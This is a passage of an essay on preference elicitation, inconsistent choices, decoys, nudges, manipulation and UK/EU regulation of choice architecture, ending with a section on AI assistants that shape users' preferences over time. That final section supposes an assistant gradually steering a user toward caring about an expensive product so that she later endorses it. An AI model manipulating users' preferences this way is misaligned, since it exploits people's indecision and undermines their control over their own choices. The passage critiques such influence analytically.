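### Acting only where every method agrees

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid asking what lies behind people's choices. They suggest that choices are a good guide to welfare "because they are choices", and not because they reflect something else. They use the term "ancillary condition" for any feature of a situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an adviser treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. They then define an unambiguous choice relation, P*:

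x P* y if, under every ancillary condition, she never chooses y when x is available.

This applies to the two gambles only if both tasks are choices between A and B, which they are if the buyer lets the woman play whichever gamble she prices higher. She then chooses A when asked directly and B when she sets prices, so neither A P* B nor B P* A holds. But P* can still rank A above a gamble with a 90% chance of only $8, as long as she favors A over it in both tasks.

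Suppose that B's prize varies. The woman prices B below A if the prize is less than $50, and she chooses B over A only if it is more than $150. P* ranks A first for prizes below $50 and B first for prizes above $150, but it doesn't rank them for prizes in between, including the actual $90.

P* cannot form a cycle, even if a person's pairwise choices do. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. If P* ranked the drinks the same way, she couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three, because she would never take a drink when the one ranked above it was available. But she must choose something, since Bernheim and Rangel would count "nothing" as one of the options. If she takes tea, P* ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa. P* leaves tea and cocoa unranked, because she took tea from the full menu but cocoa from the pair.

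Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation can rank more pairs than P* without sometimes overruling a choice. But P* gives no ranking when methods disagree, which is when the broker needs one. Very different choices can also count as best under P*. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. Under P*, either strawberry or nothing could be the best choice from the thirty.

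Random errors are also a problem, because even one careless answer would stop P* from ranking two options. The flat-hunter, whose majority choices formed a cycle, chose each flat over each of the others at least six times out of 20. If all these choices count, P* ranks none of the flats.

Before they apply P*, advisers can discard some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. The broker gets A if he discards the woman's prices and B if he discards her direct choice. He needs a reason to distrust one of them, so he faces the same problem as someone trying to purify her preferences.

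### Learning from people who choose consistently

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) point out that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives no information about people who choose inconsistently, the people most affected by how an option is presented. Goldin and Reck start with the people who choose consistently. In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising, and 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

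Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and nobody chooses an option only because it isn't the default. The company can then work out how many customers there are of each kind, even though each customer sees only one policy.

| Customers | If they must opt in | If they must opt out | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | Share | Share | 40% |
| Never share | Don't share | Don't share | 35% |
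| Follow the default | Don't share | Share | 25% |

Of the 75% of customers who make the same choice under both policies, 40 out of 75, or 53%, share their data. Goldin and Reck assume that these customers prefer what they choose. This would be wrong if, for example, an inaccurate description of how the company uses the data misled them under both policies.

Between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share their data, depending on what those who follow the default want. Comparing the default followers with similar customers who choose consistently can narrow this range. Suppose 30 of every 100 customers use the service daily, and 28 of them always share while two never do. The other 70 are occasional users, of whom 12 always share, 33 never share and 25 follow the default. If those 25 have the same preferences as the consistent occasional users, about seven of them prefer to share. That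 brings the total to 47%, so most customers prefer privacy, even though most consistent customers (40 of 75) share their data.

Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how many people follow the default, for instance by putting some under time pressure. Time pressure should affect how carefully people choose but not what they prefer. The choices of people who follow the default only when rushed can then provide evidence about what others who follow it prefer.

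Goldin and Reck applied their approach to enrollment in workplace pensions, using data from before and after changes in the default. Among employees whose choice did not depend on the default, a large majority preferred to enroll. But these employees were not a representative sample, because preferences were strongly related to sensitivity to the default. Employees who were likely to leave within two years were less inclined to enroll. Under assumptions they considered plausible, Goldin and Reck concluded that most employees overall preferred to participate.

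These methods assume that everyone prefers one option to the other. Some people may follow the default because they have no preference, and the methods would still assign them one based on what similar people want.

### Judging how people reached their answers

Another approach is to favor the answer a person gave under better conditions, with enough information and time to think. Payne and colleagues apply this idea to surveys in their building code. Hill applies it to choices more generally, and proposes judging rationality by how people form preferences instead of requiring a fixed ranking. An adviser can use either standard even if the person had no preference beforehand.

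The broker could explain the odds to the woman, show her that her answers conflict, and ask her again the next day. If she then chose A and priced it higher, he would have good reason to pick A. But better information doesn't always change people's answers. When Beauchamp and colleagues told some participants the average payoff of each gamble, it had no detectable effect on their estimated attitudes to risk.

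Two good processes can also lead to different answers. Hill notes that people who deliberate in a group, as juries do, can reach different decisions from people who deliberate alone. To choose between the results, an adviser needs a standard for which process is better, and it isn't clear who should set that standard.

In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. An adviser who values calm reflection would probably count the after-lunch choice. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar problem, in which someone's choice changes as the reward gets closer. One could argue that people judge better from a distance, or that they can properly appreciate a reward only when it is close. We can't tell from the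 choices alone which argument is right.

Kahneman thought people should set their own standard for which answer counts. In emails that Sugden published, he wrote that most people feel their choices express their "true self" better when they are calm and have had time to reflect. His example was someone who arrives at a theater and finds that she has lost her ticket or its price in cash. People are less willing to buy a ticket if they have lost the first one than if they have lost the cash. In informal studies, people who considered the lost cash first usually said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Those who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, but changed their answer when they came to the lost cash. Kahneman concluded that people trusted the answer about cash more because it reflected a broader view of their situation.

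He accepted that this approach doesn't always work. He showed people that they had given conflicting answers to a public health problem, depending on whether its wording described lives saved or lives lost. They were "dumbfounded", and didn't feel that either answer was closer to what they really wanted.

Sugden doubts that people's ideas about their true selves are stable enough to settle such conflicts. When he looks in the mirror, Joe may think his true self is disciplined, but in the cafeteria he may think it is spontaneous. Researchers could test this by asking workers after lunch, and again in the late afternoon, which of their two snack choices should count. If the workers gave the same answer both times, an adviser who followed it would at least be using the workers' own standard.

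### Protecting opportunities

Sugden would stop looking for the true preference. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes Sugden's 2018 book as an attempt to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis for judging economic arrangements. A contractarian looks for arrangements that each person would have reason to agree to. Sugden argues that people have reason to want more opportunities, even if they don't know what they will want later. Under his opportunity criterion, one set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set plus something else.

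By this standard, the broker should let the woman choose between the gambles herself. Similarly, a shop can sell both cake and fruit and let Joe buy whichever he wants at the time. Nobody has to know which one he truly prefers or decide whether he was at his best when he chose.

But sometimes a person can't choose, or one decision has to apply to everyone. A doctor still has to treat an unconscious patient, and a government can't both protect a wetland and build on it. The criterion also can't rank two sets of options unless one contains the other. If an employer replaces one pension plan with another, it removes one option and adds another, so neither set offers more opportunity in this sense. The criterion also doesn't help a cafeteria manager decide what to put at the front of the counter, because the customers have the same options either way.

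More options don't always help people get what they want, either. A decoy can change which of the other options they choose, and the shopper who took strawberry jam when there were two flavors took nothing when there were thirty. A supporter of the criterion can say that she was still free to take the strawberry, but that doesn't help her if she wanted advice.

### What each answer assumes about preferences

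Purification works only if people already have a settled preference between the options, as the discovery view holds. If the woman had no preference between the two gambles, correcting her answers would create a preference instead of recovering one. Goldin and Reck's estimates for people who follow the default rely on the same assumption.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation is most useful if people hold some preferences and lack others, though it doesn't require any particular view of where choices come from. If people constructed nearly all their preferences from cues in the question, few rankings would hold under every method. If they had a complete ranking that some methods distorted, an adviser who could identify the distorted answers should discard them instead of treating every conflict as a missing preference. Even if people do lack some preferences, a conflict doesn't prove that one is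 missing, because biased prices can hide a firm preference.

Standards for a good elicitation process suit the view that people construct preferences, since these standards don't depend on people having a ranking beforehand. Someone who holds the discovery view can also use them, because good conditions should make people more likely to report what they already prefer.

The opportunity criterion is compatible with all three positions. It is most appealing if people construct their preferences, because an adviser then often has no true preference to act on. If people have settled preferences that an adviser can reliably discover, the case for acting on them is stronger, at least when people can't choose for themselves.

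Someone who thinks people have some preferences and lack others can use different approaches for different choices. The broker can choose A over the gamble with a 90% chance of $8 without consulting the woman again, because she favors A in both tasks. But before choosing between A and B, he should ask her to think about the conflict and let her decide if she can.

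## When helping people decide becomes steering them

When an adviser asks someone to think again, his choice of questions may affect what she decides. Suppose a woman is choosing between slow broadband at £27 a month and fast broadband at £32. A debt counsellor and a salesman each add an option that they don't expect her to buy. The counsellor asks whether she would still want the fast package at £36, a price no company charges. He asks only to help her work out what speed is worth to her. The salesman adds a third package to his price list, which also costs £32 but is slower than the fast one. He hopes it will make the fast one look like a bargain.

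To answer the counsellor, she has to weigh speed against money, which brings her closer to knowing the most she would pay. Rejecting the decoy teaches her nothing about that. But the salesman could also ask the counsellor's question to find out how much he can charge her, and the counsellor could add a decoy if he thought fast broadband would help her find work.

### What separates the counsellor from the salesman

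The counsellor and the salesman have different purposes, but a good purpose isn't enough to make the counsellor's help neutral. If he believes that all his clients overspend, he may steer her with the best intentions, by asking only questions that make the fast package seem expensive. And a salesman on commission may simply give her useful, true information, such as how long a film takes to download on each package. It matters more whether someone is trying to help her reach a decision or to get her to make a particular one. The counsellor passes this test if he would be equally satisfied with either choice.

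Sellers usually gain from decoys. In a 2020 study cited by the consumer group Which?, Wu and Cosguner estimated that decoys raised an online diamond retailer's profit by 14.3%. Gain is a good reason to be suspicious, but people can also steer others without profiting, as a nurse might when she thinks a patient is about to make a mistake.

Disclosure is a better test. The counsellor can tell the woman why he is asking about £36, and his question will work at least as well. The salesman would probably rather not say, "I added this package so that you would buy the one next to it." But disclosure doesn't always remove an influence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority notes in *Online Choice Architecture* (2022) that some design practices may work just as well when people recognize them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill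 in forms about end-of-life care with one answer already selected, and the default still affected people who knew about it.

One could also ask whether the woman would reject the influence if she understood it. She has no reason to reject the counsellor's question, but she has reason to discount the decoy, because being better than a third package doesn't make the fast package worth £5 a month more than the slow one. If she had preferred the slow package all along, she can go back to it unless she has signed a two-year contract. If she had no earlier preference, she may keep the fast package anyway.

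### The inevitability argument

In their book *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine the manager of a school cafeteria who learns that the arrangement of the food affects what children eat. She has to put something first. Their argument for putting the healthy food there also applies to questions and price lists:

1. Every question or menu has some form, such as an order, a wording or a default.
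2. Every form influences what people choose.
3. Anyone who writes a question or a menu therefore influences people's choices.
4. Since she can't avoid influencing them, she may as well do it for their benefit.

The first premise is true of what people ask as well as how they ask it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask a person to make, so whoever picks a few must already have some idea of what matters. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, one has to think of asking about conflicts between telling the truth and being kind. A counsellor who asks only about price and speed has decided to leave out customer service.

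The second premise is too strong. No arrangement of dishes will get a committed vegetarian to take the beef, and decoys had no effect when people chose between films. Designers can also make influences offset one another, as Lahtinen and colleagues tried to do with even swaps. The cafeteria manager could put a different dish first each day. She would still influence what children ate each day, but no dish would gain an advantage over the term.

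Even if every form influences the people who fill it in, designing one to get a particular answer needs a separate justification. Some candidate's name has to come first on a ballot, for example, and this may win that candidate a few votes. The official who prints the ballots still shouldn't put a candidate first because she thinks he is the best, even if she is right. Several American states rotate the names instead. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch similarly argued in 2010 that using flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose something can reduce their control over their own choices, even where some influence is unavoidable.

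Thaler and Sunstein considered arranging the food at random, and they could say that a manager who knows children eat better when the fruit comes first would be negligent to shuffle the dishes. That seems right, but it's because fruit is good for children and the manager is partly responsible for their health. That she can't avoid influencing them means only that she can't escape the decision by doing nothing. An estate agent has no comparable knowledge about whether an adult should prefer a short commute to a low rent. Sugden made the related objection in 2008 that the argument assumes a planner whose job is to decide what people should end up with.

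The argument also can't justify decoys. A price list must put some package first, but the salesman can avoid a decoy's influence by leaving out the package that is slower than another at the same price.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein argue that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is meant to stop planners from imposing their own tastes. A satellite navigation system easily meets this standard because the driver chooses the destination, the system suggests a route, and she can tell whether she has arrived.

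The standard is harder to apply to people who had no preference to begin with. Suppose a company puts new customers, most of whom have no preference, on the £32-a-month package unless they ask for the slower £27 one. A year later, they say they are happy with it. They might have been just as happy with the slower package and the £60 they would have saved. Either default would then meet the standard, and the company can pick whichever earns it more money. If a default creates the preference by which people judge it, their approval is not independent evidence that it was good for them.

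If customers on the fast package resented the cost, the company could not say that they were better off by their own judgment. The company can therefore use that standard to rule out some defaults, but not to choose among those that people would learn to like. The timing of the question also matters, because Simon and colleagues found that people's extra liking for what they have just chosen tends to fade. A company that surveys people just after they sign up will probably hear more approval than one that waits.

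Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017), Sugden objects that this standard relies on the judgment of an idealized version of the person. It raises the same problems as preference purification. Sugden also doubts that people who eat unhealthily usually see themselves as failing at self-control. A man can wish he were thinner, enjoy a slice of cake without regarding it as a mistake, and not want anyone to make it harder to reach.

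Sunstein replied in 2018 by separating three kinds of case. In some, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them act on them, as with the navigation system. In others, people know they lack self-control and would welcome help, like a smoker who wants to quit. In the rest, people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or the nudge forms the preference by which they later judge it. He accepts that in this third kind of case the standard can't narrow the options to one.

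This is a good answer for drivers and for smokers who have asked for help. But the standard gives no guidance in some cases, and this limit matters most for preference construction. If many preferences are incomplete, such cases will be common and will include most of the choices that nudges can easily change.

In a 2019 paper, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed a more serious version of the problem, which arises with transformative experiences. These are experiences, such as becoming a parent, that can change what a person cares about. A woman who never wanted children may have one and be very glad of it. A policy that encouraged her to have the child made her worse off by her earlier preferences but better off by her later ones. Paul and Sunstein argue that in such cases people's own judgments may not settle what a planner should do, so the planner may have to ask directly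 which life would go better for them, a question the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

The woman choosing between law and teaching may face a choice of this kind. Ten years in court may make her care more about money and winning, while she may come to see those ambitions as childish after ten years in a classroom. A counsellor can't settle the matter by predicting that she will approve of her choice, because she may approve either way. He can tell her how each career tends to change people and let her decide which change she prefers.

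### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. In a 2018 paper on nudges, he used this idea to argue that drawing attention to a fact is manipulative if it makes the fact seem more important to the decision than it is, but not if it highlights something that really is important.

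In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein treats it as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

The table applies each account to four influences. The third is a salesman who asks the woman what she would enjoy about fast broadband before he asks whether she can afford it. According to query theory, his first question will bring more answers to mind than his second. The fourth is a clinic that invites people to a cancer screening and adds a second appointment, later and farther away, to make the first look convenient. In 2019, Sandro Stoffel and colleagues tested such a decoy in online experiments on bowel cancer screening and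 found that it increased people's interest in being screened.

| Influence | Noggle | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy on a price list | Manipulative, because it gives weight to an irrelevant comparison | Manipulative if the seller hides its purpose | Manipulative if it works as a trick |
| Default that people can easily change | Manipulative only if it relies on a mistake, such as taking the default for advice | Not manipulative if the company is open about it | Usually not manipulative |
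| Loaded question order | Manipulative if the salesman thinks cost deserves equal attention | Manipulative, because few customers would notice | Manipulative if he chose the order to keep her from thinking about cost |
| Decoy for screening | Manipulative, though the aim is good | Manipulative unless the clinic explains it | Probably manipulative, but the benefits might justify it |

The second appointment draws patients' attention to one appointment being more convenient than another, which isn't a reason to be screened. This weakens a defense the clinic might offer on Noggle's account, that screening is important and its patients give it too little thought. A letter explaining how many deaths screening prevents would instead draw their attention to the benefits of screening.

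The clinic's decoy is therefore manipulative even if its aim is good, though the aim may make it easier to excuse, depending on the patient. Someone who meant to get screened but kept putting it off has little reason to complain. Someone who had weighed the chance of a false alarm and decided against screening has more reason to complain, because the clinic bypassed a decision that was hers to make.

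Each account has trouble with some cases. On Noggle's account, an influence is manipulative if it makes someone give a consideration the wrong weight, but if the woman hasn't settled how much money speed is worth to her, it isn't clear what the right weight would be. He can still criticize the decoy, because a package she would never buy deserves no weight. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out people who manipulate openly, such as a friend who sulks until he gets his way. A company that tests a thousand price lists and keeps the one that sells the most is also a problem for all three accounts, because that list may contain a decoy that nobody put there to trick anyone. The CMA's description of online design allows for this, since it covers influence that businesses exert unintentionally.

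### Whether steering wrongs someone who had no preference

Suppose the flat-hunter would accept any price from £4 to £6.67 for each minute off her commute. An estate agent asks her a few questions that make the commute seem important, and she rents flat B for £1,000 a month instead of flat A, which costs £900 but has a longer commute. One could say the agent has done her no wrong. She didn't prefer A, so he hasn't frustrated any preference. She had to choose somehow, and if he hadn't influenced her, the weather or a friend's remark might have. She may even be grateful to him for ending her search.

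This defense is weaker than it looks, because a person with no preference between two flats still has preferences about money. Flat A rents for £900 a month, and flat B would save her 20 minutes of commuting. She would certainly pay up to £80 more for B and might pay up to £133 more, but she has no settled preference between those amounts. An agent who knows how to keep the commute on her mind can therefore charge £1,033 for B instead of £980, and gain £53 a month. Choosing B over A doesn't go against her preferences, but she would definitely rather pay £980 for it.

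Repeated steering can also leave someone worse off by her own standards, even if each step seems harmless. One recruiter could persuade the woman with no preference between law and teaching to leave a law job for teaching, and another could then persuade her to leave teaching for a law job that pays $1,000 a year less than her first. Neither recruiter would have moved her to a job she liked less than the one she had.

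Another complaint doesn't depend on money. Ruth Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and so give herself a reason to choose it. On this view, an open choice between careers is an opportunity for the woman to decide what sort of person to be. A recruiter who uses a decoy to tip her toward teaching takes away some of that opportunity for his own purposes.

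The recruiter exploited her indecision, and she can reasonably resent that even if she enjoys the job. Lunch with a favorite teacher might have swayed her just as easily, but nobody would have arranged the lunch to fill a vacancy. Her complaint is serious when the choice is between careers but hard to take seriously for broadband, because few people want to express who they are through their choice of provider, and the extra £60 a year is a better reason to object.

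### What designers of decision aids owe their users

People who design decision aids have less excuse than most for steering users unintentionally, because researchers have shown them how it happens. Asking users to answer in pounds tends to favor the cheaper flat, while asking them to answer in minutes tends to favor the one with the shorter commute. A designer who uses only one of these units, without checking whether the choice affects the result, is choosing a recommendation for some users without telling them.

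A designer's first duty is to test for this, which she could do by randomly assigning users to different versions of the aid and comparing what they choose. If the versions lead to different choices, she could ask every user both kinds of question, or vary the order of the options between users. This won't remove all influence, but it prevents her from using the aid to steer users toward a particular choice.

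A decision aid should also report how much the user's answers have settled. It could tell a flat-hunter that flat A is better if a minute is worth less than £5 to her, that flat B is better if it is worth more, and that some of her answers put the value below £5 and others above. This is less satisfying than a single recommendation, but it is more honest and shows her what she still has to decide. The aid should also let her say that she can't compare two options, without treating that answer as a tie.

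Developers of patient decision aids have a further duty when money is involved. Under international standards, they should describe the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, and disclose who paid for the aid and whether its authors stand to gain from what patients choose. A hospital that earns more from surgery could write an accurate booklet that puts questions about pain before questions about recovery, which might steer patients toward surgery. With disclosure, patients would know to look for this, but few would be likely to notice it, so an independent designer would protect them better.

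The designer of a decision aid can still state facts. If one treatment is worse in every respect, the designer should say so, because that helps patients whatever their values are. A doctor may also give her own opinion, as long as the patient can tell it is an opinion and can ask for the reasons.

### How the law treats decoys

The CMA's 2022 paper lists 21 practices that businesses use to influence choices online. It marks eight as almost always harmful according to academic research, and one of the eight is "choice overload and decoys". It doesn't mark defaults, because they can help or harm. A computer sold with its security settings on protects its owner, for example, but automatic enrollment in a paid antivirus subscription may charge her for something she doesn't need. The paper is not guidance for businesses, and the CMA states that it will judge each case on its merits.

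The CMA's view of decoys fits the evidence that sellers use them to promote expensive products. But decoy effects in real sales appear to be small, so decoys may not work very often, even if they almost always do harm when they do.

Which? wants Parliament to add dominated decoys to Schedule 20 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. In August 2023, Which? found one on the website of the broadband company Plusnet, where the Full Fibre 300 package was slower than Full Fibre 500 but otherwise the same. A regulator could identify such a package by comparing prices and speeds, without proving what the company intended or that the decoy influenced any customer.

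A company could evade a ban on dominated decoys by making the slower package £1 cheaper. Which? calls the result a close decoy. It is poor value for most people, but it is no longer dominated. Parliament couldn't just ban close decoys too, because one may be the best choice for a customer who wants to save £1 and doesn't care about speed. Which? concludes that a ban on dominated decoys would send a clear signal but wouldn't be enough to prevent harm.

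Without a ban on decoys, regulators have to use general rules against misleading customers or failing to show professional diligence. Which? thinks it is hard to predict how a court would apply these rules to a decoy, which is a genuine offer at a true price. The Financial Conduct Authority is stricter with financial firms and bars them from designing choices that push customers toward options that benefit the firm but may not be good for the customer. The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, has only voluntary commitments on fairness, though Which? expects it to challenge companies that use decoys.

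The European Union is considering broader rules. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. An annex would list designs that are always unfair. The Commission could add to that list without new legislation and, in some cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

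This is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

Most examples in press reports on the plan involve a falsehood or a trap. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out, and Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. A decoy involves neither. To bring one under the general ban, a regulator would have to show that it manipulates people or distorts their behavior, and whether it does could depend on which account of manipulation a court finds convincing. Under the existing directive, a practice distorts behavior when it impairs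 someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to make one she wouldn't otherwise have made. She needn't have had a preference beforehand, but a court would have to decide whether someone who can see every price and speed is uninformed.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the list of banned designs but think it should also cover offline practices. Under the proposal, the Commission could add a website decoy to the list but not the same decoy on a printed menu. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves users with too much of the responsibility for dealing with manipulation. This is a particular problem with influences that work even on people who recognize them.

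### AI systems that shape preferences over time

An AI assistant may ask about a person's preferences every day and adjust to her answers, whereas a price list influences a customer once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that such systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so developers should place five limits on this influence. A system shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, and she should be able to endorse the results afterward. It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

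The second of these limits has the same weakness as "as judged by themselves", because Kanwal and Tran test endorsement against the preferences a person has at the end, which the system helped to shape. If an assistant spends a year getting a woman to care about fast broadband, she will probably endorse having bought it. The limit on total change is meant to catch this, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the change, how much to allow and what baseline to use. If the baseline is a year of dealing with human salesmen, the assistant could pass easily. Limiting the amount of change also doesn't separate good influence from bad, since honest questions that help an undecided person decide may change her preferences more than a decoy would. Edelman and colleagues think the problem is relying on preferences at all, because a ranking doesn't include why someone holds it, so a manipulated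 choice counts as valid. They would have systems represent people's values and reasons as well. That might help a system detect when a woman wants fast broadband only because of a decoy, but its developers would first have to decide which reasons count as her own.
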